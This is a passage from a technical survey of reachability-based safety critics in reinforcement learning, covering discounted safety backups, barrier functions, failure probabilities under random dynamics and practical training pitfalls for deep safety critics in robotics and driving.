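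If the system fails k steps from now and then stays at −d, and no earlier margin is below c, the value is c − γ^k(c + d). The detection horizon is therefore the earlier one with c in place of m:

k < ln(1 + d/c) / ln(1/γ).

A smaller c extends the horizon but leaves a narrower range of values for comparing safe states. The table uses γ = 0.99 and d = 1. Its third column is for a network that overestimates every value by 0.05.

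| c | Steps of warning, exact values | Steps of warning, values 0.05 too high | Value of a comfortably safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 298 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 238 | 198 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 68 | 64 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

With c = 0, an error of 0.05 in the other direction would label every safe state doomed. Lowering the threshold to −0.05 prevents that and still leaves 229 steps of warning, but all safe states still have the same value. With c = 0.1, comfortably safe states are still labeled correctly without changing the threshold. A sensible c is probably a few times the critic's typical error and well below the depth of a real failure.

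For the robot between the wall and the stairwell, lowering c from 10 to 1 has the same effect as capping the margins at 1, so the robot stays by the wall.

If every doomed state reaches a margin of −d or lower within K steps whatever the controller does, all labels are exact for

c < d γ^K / (1 − γ^K).

With γ = 0.99, d = 1 and K = 100, any c below about 0.57 is enough.

### The weight that barrier functions need

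A safety filter, which overrides unsafe commands, often needs more than the right set. It needs to know how hard to brake as the system approaches the boundary. A *control barrier function* h provides this. It is a smooth function, positive inside a region, for which some control always satisfies

∇h · f + λh ≥ 0.

Under such a control, h shrinks no faster than exponentially, so the system slows down before it reaches the edge. Choi and colleagues compare four value functions by whether they satisfy this condition and whether they are well behaved:

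| Value function | Weight on the margin at time t | Barrier condition | Bounded | Continuous | Only one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted safety value | e^(−λt) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Control barrier-value function | e^(λt) | yes | no | no | no |
| Undiscounted safety value | 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| Discounted forward value | e^(λt), for past times t ≤ 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

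A weight that shrinks over time puts −λV into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, while the barrier condition needs +λV. A weight that grows over time gives the right sign, but with λ = 1 per second, a failure ten seconds away counts about 22,000 times as much as one now. The values can grow without limit, and each backup enlarges the differences between value estimates.

El-Hajj and colleagues mistakenly attribute their value function to earlier work on the control barrier-value function. Their formula has the shrinking weight in the first row of the table, so the value function's exact signs do not make it a barrier function.

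Choi and colleagues get all four properties by looking backwards along trajectories. Their *inevitable forward reachable tube* is the set of states that trajectories can reach only by passing through a starting set chosen by the designer. If the tube has a smooth boundary, it is the smallest smooth-boundary set that contains the starting set and in which the controller can keep the system despite the disturbance. The safe set is the largest region of this kind. If the tube's boundary has corners, the controller may be unable to keep the system inside, so Choi and colleagues train neural barrier functions for smooth regions that contain the tube.

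### Exact signs from an ordinary sum

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, develop the idea of encoding reachability in an ordinary sum. With the signs used here, the reward is positive in the goal region and zero elsewhere, so the best discounted total is positive exactly when the system can reach the goal before the horizon ends. This holds at every discount if the goal region is open, meaning it excludes its boundary. The method needs no special backup, so standard reinforcement learning applies. They also prove that the discrete-time solutions converge to the continuous-time value as the time step shrinks.

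The same flat region appears. In a grid test with a double integrator, the researchers could not extract the zero level set because it was "numerically degenerate". Instead, they drew the boundary from a classical solution and checked that every value inside it had the right sign. This check would miss states outside the boundary that the method wrongly included.

In a second test, Solanki and colleagues compared a trained network with a discounted grid solution. The average error was 0.0215 and the largest was 0.1006, so the sign of the network's output was unreliable wherever the true value was within 0.1006 of zero. The test also had no boundary to find, because a double integrator can reach the target from every state given unlimited time. They call the avoid version entirely analogous, and the same qualifications apply to it.

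### Contraction from time slices

Contract2Reach, by Lee and colleagues, keeps the undiscounted safety value over a finite horizon and gets its contraction from the way it discretises time. It divides the horizon into slices of length Δt and works backwards from the end, where the value equals the margin. Within each slice, it follows the dynamics for a short time Δs. Replacing the derivatives in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with differences gives

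V(s, t) = min{ g(s), (1 − β) V(s, t + Δt) + β max over actions of V(s′, t) },

with β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). This has the same shape as the family above, with the value at the next slice in place of c. The solver already knows that value, so the backup for the current slice is a contraction with factor β.

The result is exact only in the limit as Δt and Δs both go to zero. Lee and colleagues prove that it converges to the undiscounted value in this limit, assuming the dynamics and the margin are bounded and Lipschitz continuous and the control set is closed and bounded.

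At finite step sizes, the backup makes the timing inexact. It moves to the next slice with weight 1 − β and follows the dynamics within the same slice with weight β. If we treat these weights as probabilities and ignore the cap g, the motion lasts the right time on average, with a standard deviation of √(TΔt/β) over a horizon T. For a one-second horizon, steps of 0.01 seconds and β = 1/2, that is about 0.14 seconds. Smaller steps reduce this variation but require more slices, each with its own network weights.

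Training adds a second estimate from simulated rollouts and uses the lower of the two, so that errors tend to be cautious. Lee and colleagues compared the method with MPC-DeepReach, which fits a network to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and adds labels from short-term planning. The results below use each method's best learning rate. Overlap is the size of the intersection of the predicted and actual safe sets divided by the size of their union, and false successes are given as a percentage of the states predicted safe.

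| System | Contract2Reach: overlap | Contract2Reach: false successes | MPC-DeepReach: overlap | MPC-DeepReach: false successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0.996 | 0.06% | 0.974 | 1.41% |
| Quadrotor, 13 state variables | 0.993 | 0.24% | 0.998 | 0.14% |
| Networked system, 40 state variables | 0.963 | 3.04% | 0.983 | 0.25% |

MPC-DeepReach did better by these measures on the two larger systems. But on the largest one, it produced the wrong number of boundary curves in 72% of the two-dimensional slices tested, compared with 27% for Contract2Reach. Such slices make up a tiny part of a 40-dimensional space, so the errors barely affect the overlap.

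### Giving up contraction

Castellano and colleagues remove both the discount and the margin. With 1 for safe and 0 for doomed, their binary backup is

B(s, a) = 0 if s is in the failure set, and max over a′ of B(s′, a′) otherwise.

The equation has no small positive values that could be confused with zero, but it has many solutions. Every solution except the one that marks everything doomed lets the controller stay in the region marked safe by avoiding actions labelled 0. Castellano and colleagues also prove that no trajectory that starts outside this region can enter it. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, finitely many actions and an exact solution.

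A solution can still be much too cautious. At the level crossing, one solution labels a car safe only if it can stop with at least 10 metres to spare. These labels satisfy the equation because full braking preserves the spare distance and no use of the brake increases it, but they mark a car parked 5 metres before the line as unsafe.

Known-safe examples can rule out such solutions. If the state where the car is parked at 5 metres must be labelled 1, so must every state from which the car can reach it without failing. The examples therefore need to lie close to the true boundary, where a designer is least likely to know which states are safe.

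The algorithm trains a classifier on these examples and on stored transitions that the current network classifies as doomed. It recomputes the labels after each round of training and stops when the network's predictions match all of them. In a preliminary test on the inverted pendulum, it outperformed the discounted critic from 2019. But the network can match the labels on stored transitions without solving the equation at every state, so the theorem does not guarantee that the trained network is correct.

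## Handling random dynamics

Most of the backups so far assume that the state and the action determine the next state. In practice a gust of wind or a patch of ice can change it. The controller itself is often random too, because methods such as PPO explore by varying their actions. Code written for the deterministic case still runs under these conditions. It averages over whatever next states occur, so in effect it computes

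V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of E[V(s′)] },

where E is the expectation over next states. Updates from single samples average min{ g(s), V(s′) } instead, which can lower the result but never raise it. The examples below come out the same either way.

With a discount, neither version gives the probability of failure or the worst case. Training does not reveal this problem, because both versions are still contractions and training converges. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) states that the methods of Fisac and colleagues and of Hsu and colleagues apply only to deterministic environments and policies. El-Hajj and colleagues leave random dynamics to future work.

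### Why an averaged margin misleads

Suppose a system has a margin of 1. With probability p, it fails permanently and its margin drops to −1. Otherwise, its margin stays at 1 permanently. The undiscounted expected value is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. At p = 0.49, the value is 0.02, so the critic labels the state safe even though the system fails almost half the time. A worst-case backup gives −1 for every p above zero.

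The 50% cut-off comes only from the choice of margins. If the margin is m before the risk and −d after a failure, and failure has probability p, the value is m − p(m + d), which is positive for p below m/(m + d). With m = 10 and d = 1, the critic labels a state safe even at a 90% chance of failure. Rescaling the positive margins never changes the sign of the undiscounted value in a deterministic system, but with random dynamics it can change the sign and therefore the label.

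A repeated risk brings in the discount as well. If the system runs the same risk at every step, it is certain to fail eventually, and the undiscounted value is −1. The 2019 equation gives

V = (1 − γ − γp) / (1 − γ + γp),

which is positive whenever p is below (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99, the critic therefore labels a system safe if it fails after 100 steps on average.

The averaged backup does not in general return the expected lowest margin, although Ganai and colleagues describe it as returning the equivalent quantity for costs, the expected maximum cost. In an example adapted from Veviurko and colleagues, a robot has a margin of 4 now and 10 at the next step. It then chooses between a gamble, which leads to a margin of −2 or 10, and a cautious move, which leads to 1 or 3, with equal probabilities in each case. The averaged backup gives the gamble a value of 4 and the cautious move a value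 of 2, so the robot gambles and fails half the time. The expected lowest margin over the whole run is 1 for the gamble and 2 for the cautious move, which never fails.

Veviurko and colleagues correct the error by adding a running record to the state, as Nägele and colleagues do, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a similar fix. But for the single risk above, the true expected lowest margin is again 1 − 2p. Even when this average is computed correctly, its sign does not show how often the system fails.

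### Learning the probability of failure

Probabilities can be averaged without this problem. Let F(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the failure set. Then F is 1 inside the failure set, and elsewhere

F(s) = min over actions of E[F(s′)].

For tasks with a goal, let R(s) be the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal before failing. R is 1 in the goal region and 0 in the failure set, and elsewhere R(s) = max over actions of E[R(s′)]. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safe arrival as an event of this kind. Its probability is 0 or 1 in a deterministic system, and the definition also applies to random dynamics.

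An early deep-learning version of F appeared in Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. Their critic needs only a label that says whether a state is a failure, and for a policy that picks a′ in s′ it satisfies

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and γ E[Q(s′, a′)] otherwise.

The 2019 equation gives the same numbers with the opposite sign if the margin is −1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The minimum then has no effect outside the failure set, so it no longer conflicts with the expectation.

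With a failure label, the discount weights a failure after T steps by γ^T, so the critic gives exactly the probability of failing before a random end to the episode. This interpretation does not hold for margins. The critic underestimates the probability of ever failing. For example, at γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away counts as 0.37.

Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic to estimate the risk of each action and allowed only actions whose estimated risk was below a threshold. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent walked around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. The threshold has to be interpreted together with the discount, because with γ = 0.99 a threshold of 0.2 also allows actions that are certain to lead to failure more than 160 steps later. They tuned the threshold and the discount in a practice environment.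 When a simulated four-legged robot then learned to run faster, it fell in about 5% of runs, roughly a third of the rate without the critic. Their safety proof assumes that the critic is exact and that every state outside the failure set has a safe action. The car that can no longer stop before the level crossing violates the second assumption.

### Removing the discount from a probability

Without a discount, the recursions for F and R can have several solutions. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a state with two actions, one that stays in place and one that reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's true value is 1/2, but any higher estimate for staying also satisfies the recursion, and a learner with such an estimate would stay forever.

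Keeping the discount can make the learner choose the wrong policy. Xuan and Wang built a small grid world in which an agent must visit one cell and then another, while one move in five slips sideways. At γ = 0.95 they compared two policies:

| Policy | Discounted value | True probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.404 | 0.675 |
| Optimal | 0.017 | 0.780 |

The discount reduces the optimal policy's success probability as much as a delay of about 75 steps would, compared with 10 steps for the other policy.

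One remedy uses the discounted value only to find the states from which the current policy can never succeed. It sets the values of those states to zero, which leaves the undiscounted equation with one solution, and then evaluates and improves the policy without a discount. On the grid world, it found the optimal policy after seven policy improvements. The method needs a finite table, a simulator that can start from any state, and a cut-off below the smallest positive discounted value, which can be tiny when success takes a long time.

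In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) also count every failure equally, however late it comes. The risk allowed at each step has to add up to the total, so if a run of 1,000 steps may fail with probability 0.05, each step gets a budget of 0.00005. They prove that such budgets keep the total risk within the limit if the risk estimates are exact. A table can be precise enough for budgets this small, but errors of 0.01 from a neural network are too large.

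### A certified lower bound on success

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, accept a discounted value but prove what it guarantees. They set the target margin l to M in the goal region and to negative values elsewhere. The safety margin g is −M in the failure set and M everywhere else. For a fixed policy, the backup is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }.

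The Bellman operator is a contraction. Wherever V(s) is positive, the policy reaches the goal before failing with probability at least V(s)/M. The theorem assumes that the goal region and the failure set do not overlap and that the system never leaves the modelled state space.

A simpler argument than the paper's proof shows why. Let R be the policy's true probability of success, and suppose a guess V satisfies V ≤ M·R everywhere. Outside the two sets, l is negative, so the backup returns at most γM E[R(s′)], which cannot exceed M·R(s). The backup returns M in the goal region and −M in the failure set. Every backup therefore preserves the inequality, and the fixed point satisfies it too.

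The bound can be far below the true probability, partly because failed runs can count as −M instead of 0. If the next step leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to failure otherwise, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.79. Discounting over many steps lowers the bound more. A run that reaches the goal after T steps contributes γ^T M, so the bound for a guaranteed success 300 steps away is only about 0.05. If the required probability is 0.5, the bound is too low to verify even a guaranteed success more than 68 steps away.

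To offset this decay, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by a compensation factor φ(s), the average of γ^T over the successful runs from s. A separate network learns φ from successful rollouts, where a state visited k steps before arrival is labeled γ^k. They warn that the corrected estimate is no longer a certified bound. It would still be one if V and φ were exact, since the argument above also works with φR in place of R. But φ is learned, and a φ that is too low pushes the estimate above the true probability. The correction also leaves the penalty for failed runs in place, so in the one-step example it gives 0.8 instead of 0.9.

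The RAPCPO algorithm reduces cost in states where the corrected estimate meets the required probability and improves the chance of success elsewhere. It was tested with a required probability of 0.5 on two simulated walking robots with 10% random noise in their actions, and on deterministic tasks. The experiments also included a version whose value is 1 in the goal region, 0 in the failure set and γ E[V(s′)] elsewhere. Both versions used the compensation factor and the same number of training iterations.

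| Runs that reached the goal | Goal and failure labels only | With target margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (noisy) | 32% | 94% |
| HalfCheetah (noisy) | 44% | 80% |
| PointGoal | 45% | 78% |
| FixedWing | 47% | 88% |

Outside the goal region, a target margin sets the value only where V is negative, but averaging passes its effect back to earlier states, including some with a positive V. Margins closer to zero can therefore raise the bound, but for the same policy the exact bound never exceeds the exact value of the labels-only version, which counts failure as 0 and is itself a certified bound. Pan and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to training, because the labels give no signal until a run reaches the goal, while the target margins also give one elsewhere. On both noisy tasks, RAPCPO had lower costs and higher success rates than the competing methods, including So and colleagues'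 RC-PPO with twice the training. On the hopper, raising the required probability above 0.7 increased costs sharply but success rates only slightly. These success rates were measured, and the training procedure doesn't guarantee that a finished policy meets the required probability.

### An exact sum over a limited time

If a system always runs a small risk of failing, the probability that it ever fails is 1 under every policy, so it can't be used to compare policies. The probability of failing within a time limit can still differ between policies. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, for example, it is 9.5% over 1,000 steps. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) uses such a time limit to write the probability as an ordinary sum of rewards.

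One approach adds the remaining time to the state and freezes the system as soon as it enters the goal region or the failure set. The reward is 1 if the system is in the goal region when time runs out, and 0 at every other moment. Freezing keeps a run that reaches the goal there until the end and prevents a run that fails first from reaching it, so the total reward is 1 for successful runs and 0 for all others. The expected total reward therefore equals the probability of success. For a pure safety task, only the failure set freezes the system, and the reward is 1 if the system is still outside that set at the end.

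Standard actor-critic methods can maximise this sum with γ = 1, because the remaining time decreases at every step and each run gives at most one reward. Solanki and colleagues' sums show which states can reach the goal, while this one also gives the probability of reaching it.

Hoshino and Nakahira prove that a smoothed version converges to the solution of the matching Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks. They assume a bounded region with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction of the state space. Their algorithm first trains with TD3, an actor-critic method, and then gradually adds a penalty for violating the equation.

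The first test used a point that moves along a line with random noise and has two seconds to reach a target. TD3 found a good policy in all ten runs, but its probabilities were less accurate. A method that trained only on the equation failed in six of ten runs, where it learned nearly trivial value functions. Its equation errors in those runs were as small as in the successful ones, so a small equation error is weak evidence that the probabilities are right. The combined method succeeded in all ten runs and was about as accurate as the successful runs of the equation-only method.

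In the larger test, a car with seven state variables plus the remaining time had to reach a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. Training had to begin close to the drift because most runs from random starting states never reached the target and so earned no reward. Measured against simulated success rates, the mean squared error was 0.0657 for TD3 and 0.0586 for the combined method. Even the lower figure means a typical error of about 24 percentage points, so the trained network only roughly estimates the objective, although the equivalence for the objective is exact. TD3 was more accurate near the states it had visited, and the combined method was more accurate further away.

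### Choosing between expectation, probability and worst case

The worst-case backup replaces the expectation with a minimum over the possible next states:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of min over s′ of V(s′) }.

Taking the minimum over possible disturbances keeps the margin in its original units and needs no probabilities, but it requires a limit on the disturbance. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the designer has to truncate it, and the guarantee covers only disturbances within the chosen limit. Averaging over samples does not approximate the minimum, because an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 barely changes the average. Methods that train an adversary search for such outcomes directly.

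What the critic should learn depends mainly on what the designer knows about the disturbance. If a simulator reproduces how often disturbances occur, and some rate of failure is acceptable, the critic should learn the probability of failure within a stated time. If the designer knows only the limits of the disturbance, or no failure within them is acceptable, the critic should learn the worst-case margin. The sign of the expected margin is an adequate safety label only when noise barely changes the lowest margin of a run. Otherwise, the expected margin is useful at most for guiding training.

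The acceptable failure rate also has to be large enough to test. About 3,000 runs without a failure are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. For one in a million, it takes about three million runs, so a worst-case analysis with a well-justified limit is usually more practical.

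## Training a deep safety critic with the backup

Standard deep reinforcement learning code needs only small changes to train a safety critic. They are easy to get wrong, because training can also settle with a wrong terminal value and then produce a wrong safe set. The procedure is as follows:

1. Define the safety margin g and compute it at every step.
2. Run a policy with some random exploration. Store each transition as the state, the action, g(s), the next state, g(s′) and a flag that is 1 only if the run ended in failure.
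3. Draw a batch of transitions and compute a target for each one, using a slowly updated copy of the critic called the *target network*.
4. Take a gradient step that reduces the squared difference between the critic's output and the target.
5. Adjust the policy towards actions with higher values, and move the target network a small fraction of the way towards the critic.
6. Raise γ according to a schedule and return to step 2.
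7. At intervals, run the policy without exploration from many states and compare the sign of each predicted value with the outcome.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses typical settings. It trains its safety policy for 2 million steps with γ = 0.995, a batch size of 256 and a replay buffer of 200,000 transitions. Both networks have two hidden layers of 256 units. The choice of checkpoint should be based on the rollouts in step 7, because a low training loss only shows that the critic's outputs are close to its own targets.

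### The line that changes

Most code computes the target as reward + γ × (1 − done) × next value, where "done" is 1 if the run has ended. For a safety critic, this line becomes

y = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), next value }.

The algorithm determines how to compute the next value.

**Double deep Q-networks** work with a finite set of actions. The current network Q picks the action a* with the highest Q(s′, a′), and the target network Q̄ evaluates it, so the next value is Q̄(s′, a*). Hsu and colleagues give this form of the safety target.

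**Soft actor-critic** handles continuous actions, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives it as an example of the methods used for safety critics with such actions. The actor samples a′, and the next value is the lower of two target critics' values, min{ Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′) }. The standard algorithm also adds to this value an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. A safety critic should leave the bonus out, because it shifts the value and can change its sign. The actor can keep the bonus in its own objective, and Wang and colleagues describe an actor update with entropy regularisation.

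**On-policy methods** such as PPO learn V(s) from fresh runs of the current policy and can use several steps at once. So and colleagues define

Φ(x, y) = (1 − γ)x + γ min{ x, y }

and apply it repeatedly, starting from the end of a stretch of k steps:

G_k = Φ(g(s_t), Φ(g(s_{t+1}), … Φ(g(s_{t+k−1}), V(s_{t+k})) … )).

They use this formula for a reach problem, in which the policy lowers the value. For safety, the formula is the same but the policy raises the value. The earlier braking example has margins of 30, 14 and 6, a final value of 5 and γ = 0.9. These give G₃ = 8.39, so computing one target replaces three sweeps.

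PPO then averages G_k over different k with weights (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), and the longest available stretch gets the remaining weight. Here λ sets how far ahead the average extends. Subtracting V(s_t) gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better the run went than the critic predicted. In their appendix, So and colleagues print a factor of 1/(1 − λ) in place of (1 − λ), so the weights do not add up to 1. This only rescales the advantages, but it would make a critic's targets wrong.

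So and colleagues also derive the policy gradient for this kind of value. In the exact gradient, actions taken after a run reaches its lowest margin carry no weight, because they cannot change the minimum. Sampling states to match this weighting is difficult, so in practice they use all visited states. After training, they switch from the stochastic policy to one that always takes its most likely action, and fine-tune the critic on the new policy. A safety critic needs the same step, because otherwise its values describe a policy with exploration noise.

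### Terminal states and time limits

Suppose a car is 1 metre before the stop line and its next state is 1 metre past it, where the run ends. With γ = 0.9, the standard code replaces the next value with 0, and the target is 0.1 + 0.9 × min{1, 0} = 0.1. The target is positive, so the car counts as safe one step before it crosses the line. The error also affects every other state. No stored transition starts inside the failure set, so no target contains a negative margin, and the exact solution is not negative at any state.

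The correct next value after a failure is g(s′), which gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Simply removing the "done" factor does not help, because the target then uses the network's output at a state it was never trained on.

Even g(s′) can be too weak a terminal value if the run ends at first contact. Suppose the margin is 1 until the failure and the first reading inside the failure set is −0.02. An exact critic with γ = 0.99 then detects the failure only one step ahead, according to the detection-horizon formula. A fixed terminal value of −1 extends this to 68 steps without changing the failure set.

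When a run ends at a time limit, the system would have carried on, so the target should use the critic's value of the last state, as at any other step. If the code uses g(s′) instead, a car 20 metres from the line at 20 metres per second counts as safe because time ran out. If it uses 0, safe states near the end of a run get values near zero. The Gymnasium interface, which many simulators use, reports failures and time limits with separate flags, "terminated" and "truncated". Simulators that restart automatically can return the first state of the next run as s′, which makes a crash appear to lead to a safe start.

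For a reach-avoid critic, a run that ends at the goal gets the next value min{ l(s′), g(s′) }.

### Designing the margin

Wang and colleagues describe the signed distance to the failure set as the usual choice of safety margin. It gives every transition some information, while a binary margin, such as −1 in the failure set and 1 elsewhere, gives a signal only after a failure. A binary margin is easier to define for events such as a fall, and with values of −1 and 0 it gives a discounted failure probability under random dynamics. But with a binary margin, the critic no longer estimates how much room the system has before it fails.

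A safety margin can combine a distance term with a contact term. In Chen and colleagues' ball-avoidance task for a humanoid, the margin is the minimum of these two terms and a balance term. The distance term signals the ball's approach by falling from 1 to 0. The contact term drops from 1 to −1 when the ball hits, so even a light touch is a failure of depth 1.

Margins in different units need scaling before taking a minimum, or the one with the largest numbers rarely matters. Jiang and colleagues divide the gap to the obstacle and the stability margin by typical sizes and combine them with the smooth minimum

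g = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κg₁) + e^(−κg₂) ).

The soft minimum g lies below the true minimum by at most ln 2/κ. With κ = 10 and both margins at 0.05, g is about −0.02, so a state that satisfies both constraints counts as a failure. The error is conservative, but it enlarges the failure set.

After scaling, capping the positive margins near the magnitude of a failure's negative margin lengthens the detection horizon. It also keeps all values around 1, where ordinary learning rates work.

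### Data, exploration and starting values

The critic needs transitions on both sides of the safe set's boundary. A good policy rarely visits the unsafe side, so Chen and colleagues disturb the humanoid at the start of each episode to push it towards a fall. Starting episodes from random states near the estimated boundary also helps collect unsafe transitions.

Off-policy methods store old transitions in a *replay buffer* and reuse them, so crashes remain available for training after the policy has improved. Hsu and colleagues list buffer size, the discount and the network architecture as their three most important settings. They stored 10,000 transitions for a point in two dimensions and 50,000 for systems with six state variables.

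*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) fills the buffer by running the safety filter, so that training includes the same mix of ordinary and corrected actions as deployment. However, as the filter improves, failures become rare and new data can push old ones out of the buffer. Reserving part of each batch for failures would prevent this.

Exploration and the discount schedule also interact. Hsu and colleagues reduce the share of random actions from 95% to a minimum of 5% over the first 30% of the updates. In the runs with a rising γ, the discount is about 0.997 at that point, so most random actions happen while the critic can only detect nearby failures, and the buffer has to preserve the resulting transitions. A slower decline in exploration might help when failures develop slowly.

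Fitting the critic to g before training puts its initial errors in the direction that the backup corrects quickly. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) instead pre-trains only the target critic, using avoidance data, and the main critics then learn from it. This provides useful early targets, but each update also mixes some of the untrained critic into the target network.

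Training on recorded data avoids new crashes but covers only the actions that someone tried. Multi-step targets are also limited by the recorded actions, because they take the minimum over the margins that followed them. Poor driving therefore lowers the target even where better driving would have been safe. This does no harm when the critic evaluates the policy that produced the data, as in Chen and colleagues' work. But if the critic is meant to describe the best policy, it will wrongly predict failure in some situations where that policy would stay safe.

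### Why the convergence proof no longer applies

The backup is a contraction, so it shrinks the largest error over all states. Fitting a network minimises the average error over a batch, which can enlarge errors elsewhere. Suppose a critic has a single weight w, and assigns the value w to one state and 2w to the next. The margin of the first state is 1, γ is 0.9, and training uses only this transition. If w starts at −1, the target is 0.1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7. Fitting it makes the second state's value −3.4. The next two targets are about −3.0 and −5.2, and the values continue to fall without limit.

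The same thing cannot happen upwards, because no target can exceed the margin g(s). Targets have no lower limit, but clipping next values from below at the lowest possible margin adds one. This does not exclude the correct solution, which never goes below that margin.

### Overestimated values and false successes

A more common problem comes from the maximum over actions. Suppose a doomed state has ten actions with a true value of −0.1 each, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about +0.05 on average, which makes the state appear safe. Using an actor has the same effect, since training shifts it toward actions with high estimated values, including overestimated ones.

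Bootstrapping uses the critic's own estimates as targets, so it passes the error back to earlier states, where taking the maximum over noisy estimates adds to it. The cap at the safety margin g(s) does little to stop this, because the margin is usually still positive in the states leading up to a failure.

Double deep Q-networks choose the action with one network and evaluate it with another. If the two networks' errors were independent, the estimate in the example would average −0.1, the correct value. But the target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors, so using two networks reduces the bias without eliminating it.

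Using the lower estimate from two separately initialised critics biases estimates downward. If the critics' errors are independent and of the same size, the lower estimate for a fixed action averages about 0.06 below the true value. In a safety task, this leads to fewer false successes and more false failures, which is usually preferable, but low estimates are slow to recover when γ is close to 1.

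Whether to take the lower or higher of two critics depends on the sign convention. Chen and colleagues count danger as positive and take the lower value, which corresponds to the higher safety value here. They evaluate a fixed policy, so no maximum over actions inflates their values, and they are concerned about false predictions of danger that reinforce themselves. Taking the higher safety value in code that searches for the safest action would increase false successes.

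Target networks slow the feedback between errors by making the target change more slowly than the critic, but they do not remove the bias. They also slow the spread of correct information, as in the humanoid baseline discussed earlier. If the target network moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each gradient step, information about a failure 68 time steps ahead takes about 14,000 gradient steps to propagate back.

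### A filter learned without a model

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, train a critic that supplies both a safety value and a smooth correction to unsafe commands. Their method, published in January, needs neither a model nor an actor. One network learns V(s) and another learns D(s, a), the rate at which V changes under action a. For a time step Δt and γ = e^(−λΔt), where λ is the discount rate, the target for V is

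min{ g(s), (1 − γ) g(s) + γ V(s′) } − Δt q(s, a).

The first part is the 2019 backup for the action taken. Exploratory actions are rarely the best ones, so this part is usually too low. The advantage q is zero for the best action and negative for all others, and subtracting it makes up the difference. It follows from the two networks:

q(s, a) = min{ g(s) − V(s), D(s, a) + λ(g(s) − V(s)) }.

The target for D is the change in value over one step, divided by Δt:

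[ min{ g(s′), (1 − γ) g(s′) + γ V(s′) + γΔt max over a′ of D(s′, a′) } − V(s) ] / Δt.

The method assumes that the control enters the equations of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do. D is then linear in the action apart from a constant, so its maximum is easy to compute. The filter picks the action closest to the requested one, subject to D(s, a) + αV(s) ≥ 0. This is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A larger α lets the system approach the boundary faster.

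The discount limits where the program has a solution. Wherever V is below g, the best possible D is −λ(g − V), so a solution exists only if V ≥ λg/(α + λ). Where no solution exists, the filter falls back on the action with the highest D. Kim and Kim's schedule raises γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999 per step, regardless of the step's length. With steps of 0.01 seconds and α = 5, a solution therefore requires V to be at least 67% of g at the start of the schedule, but only 0.2% at the end.

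The training procedure divides each new margin by the largest seen so far and uses the lower of two critics for V(s′). The agent explores by sending random commands through the filter. An episode ends when the margin turns negative, and neither loss has a terminal flag. The measured violation therefore reaches V only through D, so D's accuracy near failures is especially important. The contraction proofs hold one network fixed while the other learns, so they do not show that training both together converges.

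On a double integrator, the learned values closely matched the exact solution, including its jumps, at four step lengths from 0.005 to 0.1 seconds. Kim and Kim then combined the filter with PPO on a double pendulum and a one-legged hopper, using rewards that conflicted with safety. This combination learned faster, reached higher rewards and had far fewer failures than PPO alone, a penalty-based version or another learned filter. A version that switched abruptly to the safest action when V fell below 0.2 did worse, although a different threshold might have improved it. After training, the quadratic program had no solution in 0.23% of a million calls on the hopper, but it never failed to find one on the other three systems. The hopper's foot contacts violate the theory's assumptions, so its results are evidence only of how the method performs in practice.

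### A critic learned from emergency manoeuvres

Jiang and colleagues' method, from June 2026, learns from recordings, because exploring with a real car at the limit of its grip would be dangerous. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs past a stationary obstacle. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million transitions, 35% of them from collision trajectories. The data contain far fewer independent manoeuvres than transitions.

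The target for Q(s, a) is the usual safety-critic target, with V(s′) as the next value. V has its own network because a maximum of Q over all actions would include actions no driver tried, and the data cannot correct their Q-values. Jiang and colleagues fit V to the Q-values of recorded actions by expectile regression, which minimizes squared error with unequal weights. The weight is 0.8 where Q is above V and 0.2 where it is below, which pulls V towards the values of the safer actions.

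V stays below the value of the best recorded action. If half the recorded actions in a state have the value 1 and half have the value −1, V is 0.6. If only a tenth have the value 1, V is about −0.38, and the critic labels the state doomed although the data contain a safe action. With these values, the critic labels such a state safe only if more than 20% of its recorded actions are safe. A weight closer to 1 would correct more of these false failures but make V more sensitive to overestimates.

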